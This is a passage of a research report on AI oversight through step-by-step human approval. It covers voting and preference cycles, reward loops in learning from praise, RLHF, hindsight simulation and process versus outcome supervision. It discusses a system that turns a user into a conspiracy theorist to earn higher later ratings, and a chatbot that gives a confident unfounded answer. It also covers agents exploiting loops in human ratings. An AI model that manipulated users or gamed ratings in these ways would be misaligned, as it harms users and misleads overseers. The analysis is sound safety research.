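3. The highest settings are excruciating, so stopping at 0 with nothing is better than stopping at 1,000 with $10 million.

An overseer who compares each setting with the next approves all 1,000 steps, and the person ends up in a state they would give up the whole fortune to escape. Quinn thought most of us are in a similar position, for example when we eat, because no single bite visibly changes our weight.

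Forecasting where the person will end up doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the person prefers the higher of two settings when the two are less than 100 apart, and the lower one otherwise. An overseer who works backwards from the top sees that a person who moves on from 900 will end at 1,000, so the overseer approves stopping at 900. By the same reasoning, a person at 800 should stop there rather than go on to 900, and so on down to 0. The person therefore refuses the first step and earns nothing, although they would prefer any setting from 1 to 99 over 0. The result also depends on where the dial ends. If it went up to 1,050, the same reasoning would make the person stop at 50 with $500,000.

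### Which premise to give up

Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, reject the idea that neighbouring settings are equally comfortable. Suppose the person tries the settings many times in varying order and describes each one. The descriptions of settings 0 and 1,000 differ, so at least two neighbouring settings must differ in how often they get a given description. For example, the person might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next one 4% of the time. This is evidence that the second setting is slightly more painful, even if the person can't feel the difference in a single comparison.

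If each setting has an overall value, *v*, the changes from step to step add up to *v*(1,000) − *v*(0). That total is negative, so at least one step must make things worse. If the pain at the top is as bad as losing $15 million, the average step does $15,000 worth of harm in exchange for $10,000. On this view, the overseer's ratings are wrong because the overseer rounds small harms down to zero. The overseer should measure the harm from each step and add it up, as with the budget for lost value described earlier.

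Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, object that this doesn't work for risks. Suppose each cigarette gives the same pleasure and has the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. The fifth cigarette is then no different from the five-thousandth, so under standard theory a person with stable preferences should smoke every one or none. Tenenbaum and Raffman think a person can reasonably smoke a few and quit. They also object to what this implies for someone whose existing back pain is at exactly the level where the self-torturer should stop. That person would have to refuse $100,000 for a single injection that makes the pain imperceptibly worse, even if nobody will ever offer another.

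Another reply is that the preferences are irrational because they form a loop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of Alex, who prefers computer B to C, A to B, and C to A, and will pay a dollar for each improvement. After three trades, Alex has the original computer and three dollars less. An overseer with such preferences should revise them before an agent acts on them. But the self-torturer's loop contains 1,001 comparisons, and knowing that they form a loop doesn't show which comparison to change.

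Tenenbaum and Raffman instead accept all three premises and deny that a person should always take the step that is best in isolation. They treat a life without severe pain as a vague project, like the unwritten book discussed earlier. To carry out the project, the person must stop somewhere acceptable and may refuse a step that looks worthwhile in isolation, but the project doesn't determine which step to refuse.

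In their example, a self-torturer who forgets all earlier steps and expects no further offers seems reasonable every week, yet still ends up in agony. An overseer who sees only the current step is in the same position. The overseer needs to see the history to judge the pattern, and needs to be able to refuse a step that they would approve on its own.

In *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Elson contends that the argument for vague projects doesn't apply to most of them and fails even for the self-torturer. The puzzle may be only a version of the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. If so, it gives us no special reason to revise the theory of rational choice.

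The philosopher Michael Bratman suggests choosing a stopping point in advance, such as setting 25, and sticking to it. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that a person who stops at 26 instead has more money and an acceptable level of pain, so it is hard to see what that person did wrong. This is a good objection to a theory of rationality, but it matters less for an overseer who needs a rule, because although stopping at a fixed limit may mean less money, anyone can check whether the agent has reached it.

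### Coherent members, incoherent group

A committee can approve a similar path even if every member has a consistent ranking. Suppose three voters rank four options from best to worst, as the table shows. The committee starts with *a* and decides each proposal by majority vote.

| Proposed change | Voter 1: b, a, d, c | Voter 2: c, b, a, d | Voter 3: a, d, c, b | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a to b | For | For | Against | Approved, 2–1 |
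| b to c | Against | For | For | Approved, 2–1 |
| c to d | For | Against | For | Approved, 2–1 |
| d to a | For | For | For | Approved, 3–0 |

After three approved steps, the committee has *d*, which every member likes less than *a*. If someone then proposes *a*, the committee votes unanimously to return to it, and the cycle can repeat.

Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that if every option would lose to some other by majority vote, somebody who controls the proposals can lead the group from any option to any other through a sequence of votes. His theorem assumes that options vary along at least two dimensions, that each voter has an ideal point and prefers whatever is closer to it, and that voters honestly compare one proposal at a time with the current option. Norman Schofield proved a version for a wider class of smooth preferences in 1978.

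Suppose three councillors are voting on changes to the budgets for roads and parks, in millions. One wants no change (0, 0), one wants 4 more for roads (4, 0), and one wants 4 more for parks (0, 4). They start from a compromise of 1 more for each, or (1, 1). Any two councillors are indifferent between a budget and its mirror image in the line through their ideal points, so both will vote for a budget just short of that mirror image. Four such votes can take the council to approximately

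(1, 1) → (−1, 1) → (3, 5) → (3, −5) → (9, 1).

All three councillors prefer the original compromise to the last budget. Four more votes of the same kind can move the budget to about (17, 1), and further votes can move it any distance.

If the council were voting on only one budget, the middle councillor's ideal would beat every other proposal, and the theorem wouldn't apply. Even with two budgets, the theorem shows only that a bad sequence of proposals exists. Someone still has to find it and make the proposals in order. Unlike a myopic agent, an agent that plans ahead to get a particular budget approved has a reason to do this. But a myopic agent could still end up with a bad budget by proposing whatever would win the next vote.

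### Plans that the overseer later rejects

A single overseer can also disagree with their earlier self. Suppose an overseer has four weeks to finish a tax return. The job takes 6 units of effort if done in the first week, 8 in the second, 11 in the third and 15 in the last. The overseer always counts effort in the current week in full and any later effort at half.

| Week | Do it now | Do it next week, as it looks now |
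|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 11 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 15 | – |

The overseer approves a delay three times and finally spends 15 units of effort. In the first week, they would have counted that later effort at half, or 7.5 units, which is still more than the 6 they avoided by delaying. The only thing they got wrong was expecting each time to do the work the following week.

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), the economist Robert Strotz analysed this problem for a person who weights future satisfaction by how far away it is. He proved that the person will in general keep to their original plan only if the weight falls at a constant rate, so that each extra unit of delay multiplies it by the same factor. The relative importance of two dates then stays the same as they approach. The discount γ^*k* in reinforcement learning meets this condition.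 The overseer of the tax return violates it, because they count next week half as much as this week but the week after just as much as next week.

Strotz describes two ways to deal with such a conflict. One is consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan that one will actually follow. The overseer can predict that they would delay in the third week. They would also delay in the second, because doing the work then would take 8 units and leaving it until the last week would count as only 7.5. The choice in the first week is therefore between doing the work immediately, which takes 6 units, and leaving it until the last week, which counts as 7.5. The overseer approves doing it immediately.

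The other way is commitment, as when Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast. An overseer who can bind themselves in the first week will choose to do the work in the second, because they count that later effort as only 4. By the first week's standard, commitment therefore gives a better result than consistent planning, although the actual effort rises from 6 to 8. In the second week, the overseer would want to break the commitment.

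Strotz thought uncertainty about their future tastes and opportunities keeps people from committing themselves more often. A commitment can stop an overseer from giving in to temptation, but it can also stop them from using new information, which was the reason to wait before building in the valley.

He also doubted that we can just defer to what the person wants, since "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals". He suggested trusting people's decisions about how to divide resources between future dates, as long as none of the dates is close. For step-by-step approval, this would mean setting the rules well before the first tempting step, but that wouldn't help an overseer whose values have changed by the time the rules apply.

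### When the steps change the overseer

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the standard model of states and rewards to people whose judgments change. In the extended model, θ stands for everything about a person that affects their evaluations, such as their beliefs, preferences and emotions. An action can change θ as well as the state, and people with different θ may rate the same step differently.

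In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob rates this at −100 at first, but at +100 once he has become a conspiracy theorist. A system that maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on each later one. If the task lasts at least three steps, the system's best policy is to convert him.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a person who can change only once. If the best long-run average rating after the change is higher than any the system could get without it, a system with a long enough horizon will cause the change.

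A myopic system has no such incentive to convert Bob, but it can still change people. In another of their examples, clickbait gets a higher immediate rating but disillusions users, who then rate later recommendations lower. A myopic system always shows clickbait, while one that plans ahead avoids it because it predicts those lower ratings. Shortening the planning horizon can therefore remove some kinds of influence while causing others.

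These examples differ in why the person changes. The system converts Bob to get higher ratings later, whereas the users' disillusionment is a side effect of steps that the myopic system chooses for another reason. People also change without any AI system, so Carroll and colleagues measure influence against how the person would have changed if the system had done nothing.

An approver's standards can shift a long way without anyone intending it. Suppose an editor slightly prefers blunter drafts and approves any draft that is at most 1 point blunter than the last one on a 100-point scale. If the editor gets used to each draft, a myopic writer can raise the bluntness from 10 to 60 in 50 steps, although the editor would have rejected a draft at 60 on the first day. Myopic training removes the incentive to plan such a shift, but the shift can still happen. To detect it, the editor could occasionally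 rate some old drafts again and compare the new ratings with the original ones.

As with the brainwashing plan discussed earlier, Bob has to rate a step before it changes him. Otherwise even a myopic system has an incentive to convert him.

### Whose judgment counts?

If an editor's ratings of the same drafts have changed, the editor may have learned something or just become used to bluntness. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for such cases. They find that each can either reward unwanted influence or be so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable choice.

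One option is to use the earlier overseer's judgment. This prevents a system from gaining by making the overseer easier to please, but it also prevents the overseer from improving. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, then by that standard the system should keep him one and convert him back if he changes his mind. The earlier judgment can also favour a change that the person later hates. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. By his original judgment, the system should push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would then rate every step at −10.

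Using the later overseer's judgment allows for learning, but it gives the system even more freedom to choose what that overseer will think. Using the judgment the person would have reached without the system avoids this particular circularity. However, this standard gives the system no credit for helping the person think better than they would have alone, and it could still favour pushing the reluctant poet.

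Carroll and colleagues also propose a standard that every version of the person would accept. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total reward from policy π, as judged by a person in condition θ. The policy is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every θ the person could reach.

The system then picks a passing policy that no other passing policy beats for one θ without doing worse for another. The test allows a tutor to change a student if the student would approve both before and after. But in Bob's case, only doing nothing passes. An overseer could reasonably use the test only for steps likely to change their judgment, and accept that it will block some good ones.

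We can't tell from Bob's ratings alone which standard is right. If Bob were a child who hated piano practice at first and later loved it, the ratings could be the same, but many people would approve of the change. The example assumes that we know how every version of Bob would rate every step, so the difficulty isn't just a lack of information about him.

### A condition that rules out cycles

Let *g(x, y)* be the rating of a move from state *x* to state *y*. The overseer's ratings are consistent if they add up to zero around every closed loop:

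g(x₁, x₂) + g(x₂, x₃) + … + g(x_n, x₁) = 0.

This holds exactly when we can give each state a score, *v*, such that

g(x, y) = v(y) − v(x).

We can find the scores by giving one state a score of 0 and adding up the ratings along any route from it to each other state. Two routes to the same state must give the same total, because going out along one and back along the other makes a loop. The scores have the same form as the potentials in reward shaping with γ = 1.

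Pass-or-fail approval requires only the weaker condition that no sequence of approved steps returns to its starting point. If there are finitely many states, this means we can number them so that every approved step leads to a higher number.

The overseer has to apply either condition to every comparison they would make, including those the agent never faces. The self-torturer can only move up, so the available steps contain no loop, and numbering the states by their settings passes the test. The 1,000 comparisons between neighbouring settings don't reveal the problem. It appears only when we also ask the person to compare setting 1,000 with setting 0, one of 500,500 possible pairs.

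A gate that approves any step that isn't worse is too lenient, because a series of such steps can leave someone worse off. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kay prefers a seven-day beach holiday to a six-day one but can't rank either against a painting course. The gate would let an agent swap her seven-day holiday for the course, and then the course for the six-day holiday. Kay would lose a day even though her preferences contain no loop. Approving only definite improvements would prevent this, but it would block both swaps, even if Kay would be happy with the course.

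Groups, too, must give something up to be consistent. The three voters could give 3 points to their first choice, 2 to their second, 1 to their third and 0 to their last. Options *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* would then get 6, 5, 4 and 3 points, so the committee would refuse all three steps that led it from *a* to *d*. But if *a* and *b* were the only options, the same method would choose *b*, by two votes to one. Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking, respect unanimous preferences, and compare each pair without regard to the other options, unless one member always gets their way.

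An easier safeguard is to compare each proposal with the starting point as well as with the current state. The committee would move from *a* to *b* but refuse *c*, because *c* loses to *a* by two votes to one. The self-torturer who prefers the lower of two settings when they are at least 100 apart would stop at 99. This safeguard ensures that the overseer prefers the result to the starting point, but the result may not be the best available. It also fails if the steps have changed the overseer, because the changed overseer makes the comparison, as when Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist and is glad that the system converted him.

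## What people are judging when they rate a step

A rating can measure a step's immediate result, its progress towards a goal, or everything the overseer expects to follow from it. Overseers rarely say which one they mean, and an agent that assumes the wrong one can fail even if every rating was sensible. To find out which one people mean, researchers have had them train simple game-playing programs, virtual dogs and robots.

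Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, built an agent that people train by pressing one key for approval and another for disapproval. Their method, TAMER, learns to predict how the trainer would rate each available action, then takes the action with the highest predicted rating, without considering the ratings later actions might receive. Knox and Stone assumed that trainers give forecast approval. They reasoned that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects, so adding up ratings over time would not help.

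Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, where the player stacks falling pieces and clears full rows. By the third game, the agents cleared about 66 rows per game on average, while none of the other learning methods in the comparison cleared more than about 5. But after thousands of games, two of those methods cleared roughly 350,000 and 590,000 rows per game. Most of the trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent's play any further. The agent's simple model of their ratings may also have limited its performance, so these results don't measure only how far ahead the trainers could see.

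### What happens when an agent adds up praise

Most reinforcement learning agents maximise a sum of rewards, so an agent that treats praise as a reward would usually add it up. Suppose a trainer wants a dog to walk along a path and into a house, where the session ends. The trainer gives +1 for each step towards the house, −0.5 for each step away from it, and +2 for going in. The right step always has the highest rating, so a myopic dog, which considers only the next rating, walks straight in.

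A dog that adds up its ratings can score higher by stopping at the door, stepping back and returning than by going in, because it earns 0.5 each time it does this. If each later rating counts γ times as much as the one before, the dog never goes in once γ is above about 0.9. Raising the reward for going in to 20 only moves this threshold to about 0.99, and if γ is 1, no reward is large enough to make the dog go in.

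In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone call such a loop a positive circuit. They took records from 19 people who had trained a simulated car to climb out of a valley, built a fixed model of each person's ratings, and trained new agents on these models with different values of γ. All 19 models led to the worst possible performance with γ = 1, and 18 did with γ = 0.99. For every model, the agent with γ = 1 collected more predicted praise per attempt than the one with γ = 0.

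The 19 people had originally trained a myopic agent, so they may have adapted their ratings to it. To rule this out, Knox and Stone had 42 other people train a robot in a maze whose shortest route took 19 moves. They set γ in advance to one of five values between 0 and 1. Success again fell as γ rose, and the models of 35 of the 42 trainers contained a positive circuit. One trainer, whose robot had a γ of 0.9, noticed that it hardly responded to praise and only punishment worked.

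The loops are common partly because people are generous with praise. In two earlier experiments that Knox and Stone re-examined, 45 of 46 trainers gave more praise than punishment, including eight whose Tetris agents couldn't clear ten rows a game. But generosity isn't the only cause, since half of the maze trainers who mostly punished also created a positive circuit.

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, got far-sighted agents to work in the maze by returning the robot to the start each time it reached the goal, so it could keep earning ratings. With this change, the robots did about equally well for every γ below 1. In the dog example, suppose the walk takes three steps, rated +1, +1 and +2. If the dog returns to the start each time it enters the house, walking in earns about 1.33 per step, while pacing at the door earns only 0.25.

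When Knox and Stone blocked the usual path near the goal, 9 of the 19 successfully trained far-sighted robots (γ = 0.99) found another way, but none of those with γ below 0.9 did. An agent that adds up ratings can sometimes work out where the trainer wanted it to go, while a myopic agent learns which steps the trainer approves of, so the trainer has to guide it again whenever the situation changes.

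This advantage may be hard to obtain in larger tasks. The robot could recalculate the value of all 30 positions in the maze many times between moves, which is impossible when there are too many positions. A version that mostly updated positions near its current one did much worse, even with restarts. Knox and Stone therefore recommend myopic learning for practical applications and treat far-sighted learning from human ratings as a research problem.

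Their last experiment added a pit to the maze. In the version where the session ended at the goal or the pit, robots that mostly updated the values of nearby positions were more likely to reach the goal at least ten times during training than robots that calculated values thoroughly. Knox and Stone suspect that the less thorough robots were worse at finding the loops. When the sum of the ratings doesn't reflect what the trainer wants, an agent that is worse at maximising that sum can serve the trainer better.

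### Praise as a message

People could create these loops by accident, or because they never meant the learner to treat praise as something to accumulate. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) tested these explanations in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, using virtual dogs on a grid of nine tiles. The dogs had to follow a path to a house without entering the garden. In the first experiment, 39 people rated 24 separate moves, each by a different dog, on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). Only one person's ratings looked designed for a dog that maximises its total reward.

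A dog that walked most of the path and then returned to the start through the garden would have earned an average of 1.20 per lap. A fuller analysis in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) found that 36 of the 39 people had created at least one positive loop. Thirty-five of them said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all, so the loops weren't due to a belief that dogs disregard later rewards.

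Ho and colleagues conclude that people use praise to tell the learner that a move was correct. On this reading, a rating of +1 means "correct" rather than measuring an amount, so adding it to other ratings makes no sense. The rating is closest to forecast approval, because a move is correct if it belongs to the route the teacher has in mind. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, similarly found that people expected a harmless punishment that sends a message to work as well as a harmful one.

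But many teachers' ratings didn't indicate which way the dog should go. Sixteen of the 39 people praised almost any step onto a path tile, even if the dog was walking away from the house. Such ratings give a myopic dog little help, because it earns praise in both directions. Ho and colleagues suggest that these teachers may have wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path before teaching it where to go. Myopic optimisation prevents the dog from exploiting loops in the ratings, but it can't make up for the missing information about direction.

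The researchers then checked whether teachers would change their ratings after seeing a learner exploit them. They had 180 people each train one of six learning programs for ten simulated days. Four of the programs maximised the sum of the ratings, and two treated each rating as evidence about what the teacher wanted. People taught all six to stay on the path, but only the two that treated ratings as evidence reliably learned to enter the house. The other four kept collecting praise on the path, and their teachers didn't reduce praise for the intermediate steps in response.

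The four programs were capable of learning the task, since a simulated teacher could teach all six by punishing moves into the garden or backwards and giving a large reward only for entering the house. The human teachers had similar difficulties in two further experiments, one with dogs that never tried random moves and one with learners that looked like preschool children.

These teachers already knew the correct route, which was four steps long and entirely visible on the screen. The experiments are therefore good evidence about how people express a judgment, but little evidence about how well people can judge a step whose consequences are distant or hidden.

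### Ratings that depend on the learner's habits

If praise only meant "correct", a given step would get the same rating however the learner had behaved before. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this by having people train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells. In the first two rounds, some dogs behaved badly, some acceptably and some well. In the third, every dog took the acceptable route, which avoided the forbidden cells but was longer than necessary. The table gives people's ratings of the first step of that round, on a scale from −50 to 50.

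| Dog's earlier behaviour | Change in the third round | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Improvement | +9.8 | +24 |
| Acceptable | None | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | Decline | −10.8 | −18 |

Most people praised the same step if the dog had been worse before, and punished it otherwise. MacGlashan and colleagues propose that a rating measures the step's advantage, which is the value of taking the step minus the value of following the learner's current policy.

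The experiment supports the general idea better than the exact formula. A dog that repeats its usual behaviour has an advantage of zero, but people gave these dogs the lowest average rating, perhaps to punish them for failing to improve. Ho and colleagues also found ratings that were higher than the formula predicts. When a dog had performed perfectly for seven days, its correct steps also had an advantage of zero. Praise from the 41 teachers had declined over time, as the theory predicts, but they still gave these steps an average of about 0.4 on a scale up to 1.

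Ratings that depend on the learner's current behavior can mislead an agent that treats them as permanent. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10, and the agent always takes the worst one. Compared with this habit, the middle action has an advantage of +5 and the best has +10. Once the agent switches to the best action, that action's advantage falls to 0. If the agent still remembers the middle action's rating as +5, it will prefer that action and unlearn its improvement. MacGlashan and colleagues report that TAMER can unlearn in this way when praise declines.

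Their own method, COACH, uses each rating to adjust the policy directly. Praise makes an action more likely, punishment makes it less likely, and a rating of zero changes nothing. The agent can therefore keep a good habit after the trainer stops praising it. The researchers used COACH to teach five behaviours to a small robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds.

*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant of COACH converges if the ratings are exact advantages. The proof relies on advantages averaging to zero when the agent follows its current policy. Including later ratings in a step's total therefore doesn't change the total's expected value.

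### Preferences and regret

Many AI systems learn from comparisons instead of scores. A person sees two short clips of an agent's behaviour, or two answers from a language model, and picks the better one. The system then fits a reward function to these choices, usually assuming that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward.

Suppose an agent is ten steps from a goal and every step costs 1. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Most people would prefer the first clip, even though both have a total reward of −2 and so should be rated equally under the usual assumption. The second clip leaves the agent twelve steps from the goal, so it will need at least four more steps in total than if it had gone straight there. These four steps are its regret, which is how much worse it did than the best possible behaviour.

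*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that regret described people's choices better than total reward did. It also proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret are enough for a learner to identify the best policies, which comparisons based on total reward don't guarantee in some common situations. If people choose by regret, their preferences already depend on a forecast of how well the agent could have done from each position.

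*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) shows that when a learner wrongly assumes people compare total rewards, it learns the advantage of each step under the best policy and treats that advantage as a reward. It then adds up the advantages across steps, even though each one already accounts for future rewards.

The mistake is harmless if the learned advantages are exact. The best steps in each state then have an advantage of 0, and all other steps have negative advantages, so no loop can have a positive total. An agent that adds up the advantages can get at most 0, and only by always taking a best step. This is true for any γ, so myopic and far-sighted agents both behave optimally.

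Small errors in the learned advantages can matter more. If every advantage is too high by the same amount, comparing clips of equal length can't reveal the error, because both totals rise equally. Suppose again that every step has a reward of −1, so standing still has an advantage of −1. If every learned advantage is 1.2 too high, standing still has a learned advantage of 0.2 per step. An agent that uses these advantages as rewards and adds them up without discounting will then never finish the task.

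Learned advantages that are too low can make an agent end the task as soon as possible. Suppose the agent is ten steps from the goal but could jump into a pit, which ends the task and has a true advantage of −5. If every learned advantage is 1 too low, walking to the goal adds up to −10 and jumping scores −6, so the agent jumps.

A myopic agent would avoid both failures because it compares only the steps available in its current state, where a constant error cancels out. A far-sighted agent would also avoid them if every trajectory had the same number of steps, since the error would change every total equally. Errors that differ between steps don't cancel and can mislead either agent.

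### Rating an answer before and after its consequences

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare or score the model's answers. The rater usually sees an answer before anyone has acted on it. Suppose a shopper asks a chatbot whether a kettle will fit on a narrow shelf. The chatbot has no information about the kettle's width but confidently replies that it will fit. The shopper is pleased and rates the answer highly, but discovers after delivery that the kettle is too wide.

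*RLHS* (2025) tests a remedy called hindsight simulation. Before rating an answer, the evaluator sees a simulated account of what happens afterwards, such as the kettle arriving and not fitting. In simulations of three kinds of consultation and in experiments with people, models trained on these ratings were significantly more useful to users than models trained on immediate ratings, and user satisfaction remained high. The paper also reports some evidence that the improvement carried over to other tasks.

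If people could fully foresee the consequences of an answer, seeing a simulation first would not change their ratings. The improvement is therefore evidence that immediate ratings are poor forecasts, at least when the rater depends on the chatbot for information. The raters didn't necessarily have bad judgment, since the shopper couldn't have known the kettle's width.

Consultations like these are an easy case for hindsight, because one piece of advice leads to one decision with a fairly clear result. *RLHS* acknowledges that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages. To judge how a decision will look in five years, an overseer needs a simulator that can predict five years ahead, and any prediction errors will affect the rating. Rating by outcomes can also reward an agent for misleading steps that produce a good-looking result.

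Even within a single conversation, the best reply may look worse at first. Suppose a user asks for a weekend itinerary without mentioning whether children are coming. The chatbot can guess or ask. The whole conversation is worth 9 to the user if the guess is right, 5 if the user has to correct it, and 8 if the chatbot asks first. If the guess is right a third of the time, guessing is worth about 6.3 on average, so the chatbot should ask.

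A rater who compares only how immediately useful the first replies are will prefer a guessed itinerary to a question, because the question contains no itinerary. If raters compare many complete conversations instead, they will prefer the question, without having to forecast anything. Someone who rates only the first reply can also conclude that asking is better, but has to predict how the user will answer and how well this chatbot will use the answer. Even a sensible question has little value if the chatbot tends to ignore what users tell it.

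## Rating steps or rating outcomes in training language models

Developers can give a language model feedback on each step of its work (process supervision) or only on the finished result (outcome supervision). With either kind of feedback, they can train the model to optimise only one step ahead, as in myopic optimisation, or over the whole task.

| Optimisation looks ahead | Feedback on each step | Feedback on the result |
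|---|---|---|
| One step | Take the next step that raters would consider most correct | Take the next step most likely to lead to a good result, judging by past results |
| Whole task | Maximise the sum of the step ratings | Reinforce every step of the attempts that succeed |

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) tests two opposite corners of this table. In one experiment, the model proposed 96 versions of the next line of a solution, a reward model trained on human labels picked the best, and the model continued from there. In another, the model wrote whole solutions and learned from those with the right final answer. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) combines feedback on results with step-by-step choice by using a model trained on final answers to guide the selection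 of partial solutions. Knox and Stone's far-sighted robots received a trainer's feedback on each step and optimised the total praise over the whole task.

Confusing the two choices can lead to wrong conclusions about safety. Uesato and colleagues argue that rating individual actions removes the incentive to manipulate the user, which is true only if the system is trained to look only one step ahead. Bob rated every step, but a system that maximised the sum of his ratings still had an incentive to make him a conspiracy theorist.

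### Early comparisons in mathematics

Uesato and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter language model on school word problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with the right answer contained a wrong step. In one such solution, the model multiplied by two because "there are 2 days in a day".

| Training | Wrong final answer | Faulty reasoning behind a right answer |
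|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, then whole solutions chosen by a reward model trained on results | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then single steps chosen by a reward model trained on step labels | 12.9% | 3.8% |

In the first two rows, the model answered by majority vote among 96 attempts. In the last two, a reward model weighted the votes. Feedback on final answers alone produced almost as many right answers as imitation, but many more of those answers rested on faulty reasoning.

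The last two rows are nearly equal, so choosing one step at a time lost almost nothing here. The difference was larger when each model had only one attempt, with 31.2% of answers wrong after training on whole solutions and 34.4% after training on single steps. The reward model trained on results also learned something close to step supervision. Its scores agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the labels it was trained on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model found it easier to recognise a wrong step than to work out the answer.

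In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) found a clearer advantage for step feedback on harder, competition-style problems. People labelled 800,000 steps as positive, negative or neutral, and a reward model based on GPT-4 learned to predict the labels. It scored each solution by multiplying the estimated probabilities that each step was correct. When it picked the best of many solutions, 78.2% of its choices had the right answer. On recent science and mathematics exams, 72.9% of its choices were right, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes and 61.3% for majority voting.

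The two large reward models had different training data, so Lightman and colleagues also trained small ones on identical solutions, using the large step-trained model to supply the labels. Step labels were again better than outcome labels at every amount of data. But the researchers used the reward models only to choose between finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that step labels help a reward model find mistakes, but little evidence about whether an agent that follows a reward model step by step reaches a good outcome.

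### What developers do now

By 2026, outcome feedback was the usual way to train agents built on language models. *Beyond Trajectory Rewards* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the GRPO method and its variants as dominant. In GRPO, the model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt scores 1 for success or 0 for failure. The method subtracts the group's average from each attempt's score and applies the result to every step of that attempt. If two of eight attempts succeed, each step in those two gets 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 before rescaling, and each step in the other six gets −0.25. GRPO therefore reinforces useless steps in successful attempts and discourages good steps in failed ones.

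*PRO-Step* (2026) reports that research on step-scoring models still concentrates on formal reasoning, where logic can settle whether a step is correct. *LeanPRM* (2026) notes that the labels used to train these models come mostly from human annotators or sampled continuations. With sampled continuations, a model completes the task many times from a given step, and the share of right answers becomes the step's score. This method assigns outcome feedback to steps. In this report's terms, it is forecast approval, with past results in place of the overseer's judgment. Agents need something like this even more than mathematics does because, as *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out, a single action is often not clearly correct or incorrect.

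### How much a score at the end can teach

It seems obvious that a learner who sees only the total reward needs far more data than one who sees the reward for each step. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that this is often wrong when the learner works from a fixed set of recorded trajectories. Their learner looks for a function that gives every step a reward and whose sums best fit the recorded totals. It then treats those rewards as if somebody had observed them. For any policy, the error in its estimated value is at most a constant times

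T^{3/2} × √(C × log(N/δ) / n),

where *T* is the number of steps, *n* the number of recorded trajectories, *N* the number of candidate reward functions (one of which must be correct) and 1 − δ the level of confidence. *C* measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, over all steps, between how often the policy takes an action in a given state and how often the recordings contain it.

Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options each, the rewards add up across steps, and the recorded agent chose by coin toss every time. A policy that always takes the first option takes it twice as often as the recorded agent did, so *C* is 2. But the policy's complete trajectory appears only about once in a million recordings. Earlier analyses depended on that factor of a million, which grows exponentially with the length of the task, while Jia and colleagues show that *C* is enough.

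The proof is difficult because errors can cancel. A learner might overrate one step by 1 and underrate a later one by 1, and still fit the total. If some recordings contain only one of the two steps, their totals reveal the mistake. If the two steps always occur together, the learner can't tell how much each contributes, but the errors still cancel for any policy that the recordings cover.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, worked out how much more data a learner needs when it sees only each trajectory's total reward. With good coverage, the learner needs a number of trajectories proportional to *T*⁴/ε² to come within ε of the best policy, ignoring logarithmic factors. When the learner sees a reward for every step, the known lower limit is proportional to *T*³/ε². The extra factor of *T* is unavoidable even when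 there are only two actions and their results are certain. Comparisons between whole trajectories work about as well as total rewards, apart from constants that depend on how people compare.

These guarantees require the total to be a sum. Suppose instead that a lock has 20 switches and opens only if all of them are right. Ren and Xie prove that, for goals like this, the number of recordings a learner needs can double with every extra step. For 20 switches, their bound implies that a learner needs about 262,000 random attempts before its expected loss can fall below one-eighth of the prize. Nearly every attempt fails, and a failed attempt gives almost no information about which switches are wrong. With feedback on each switch, the learner could work out the whole combination from a single attempt.

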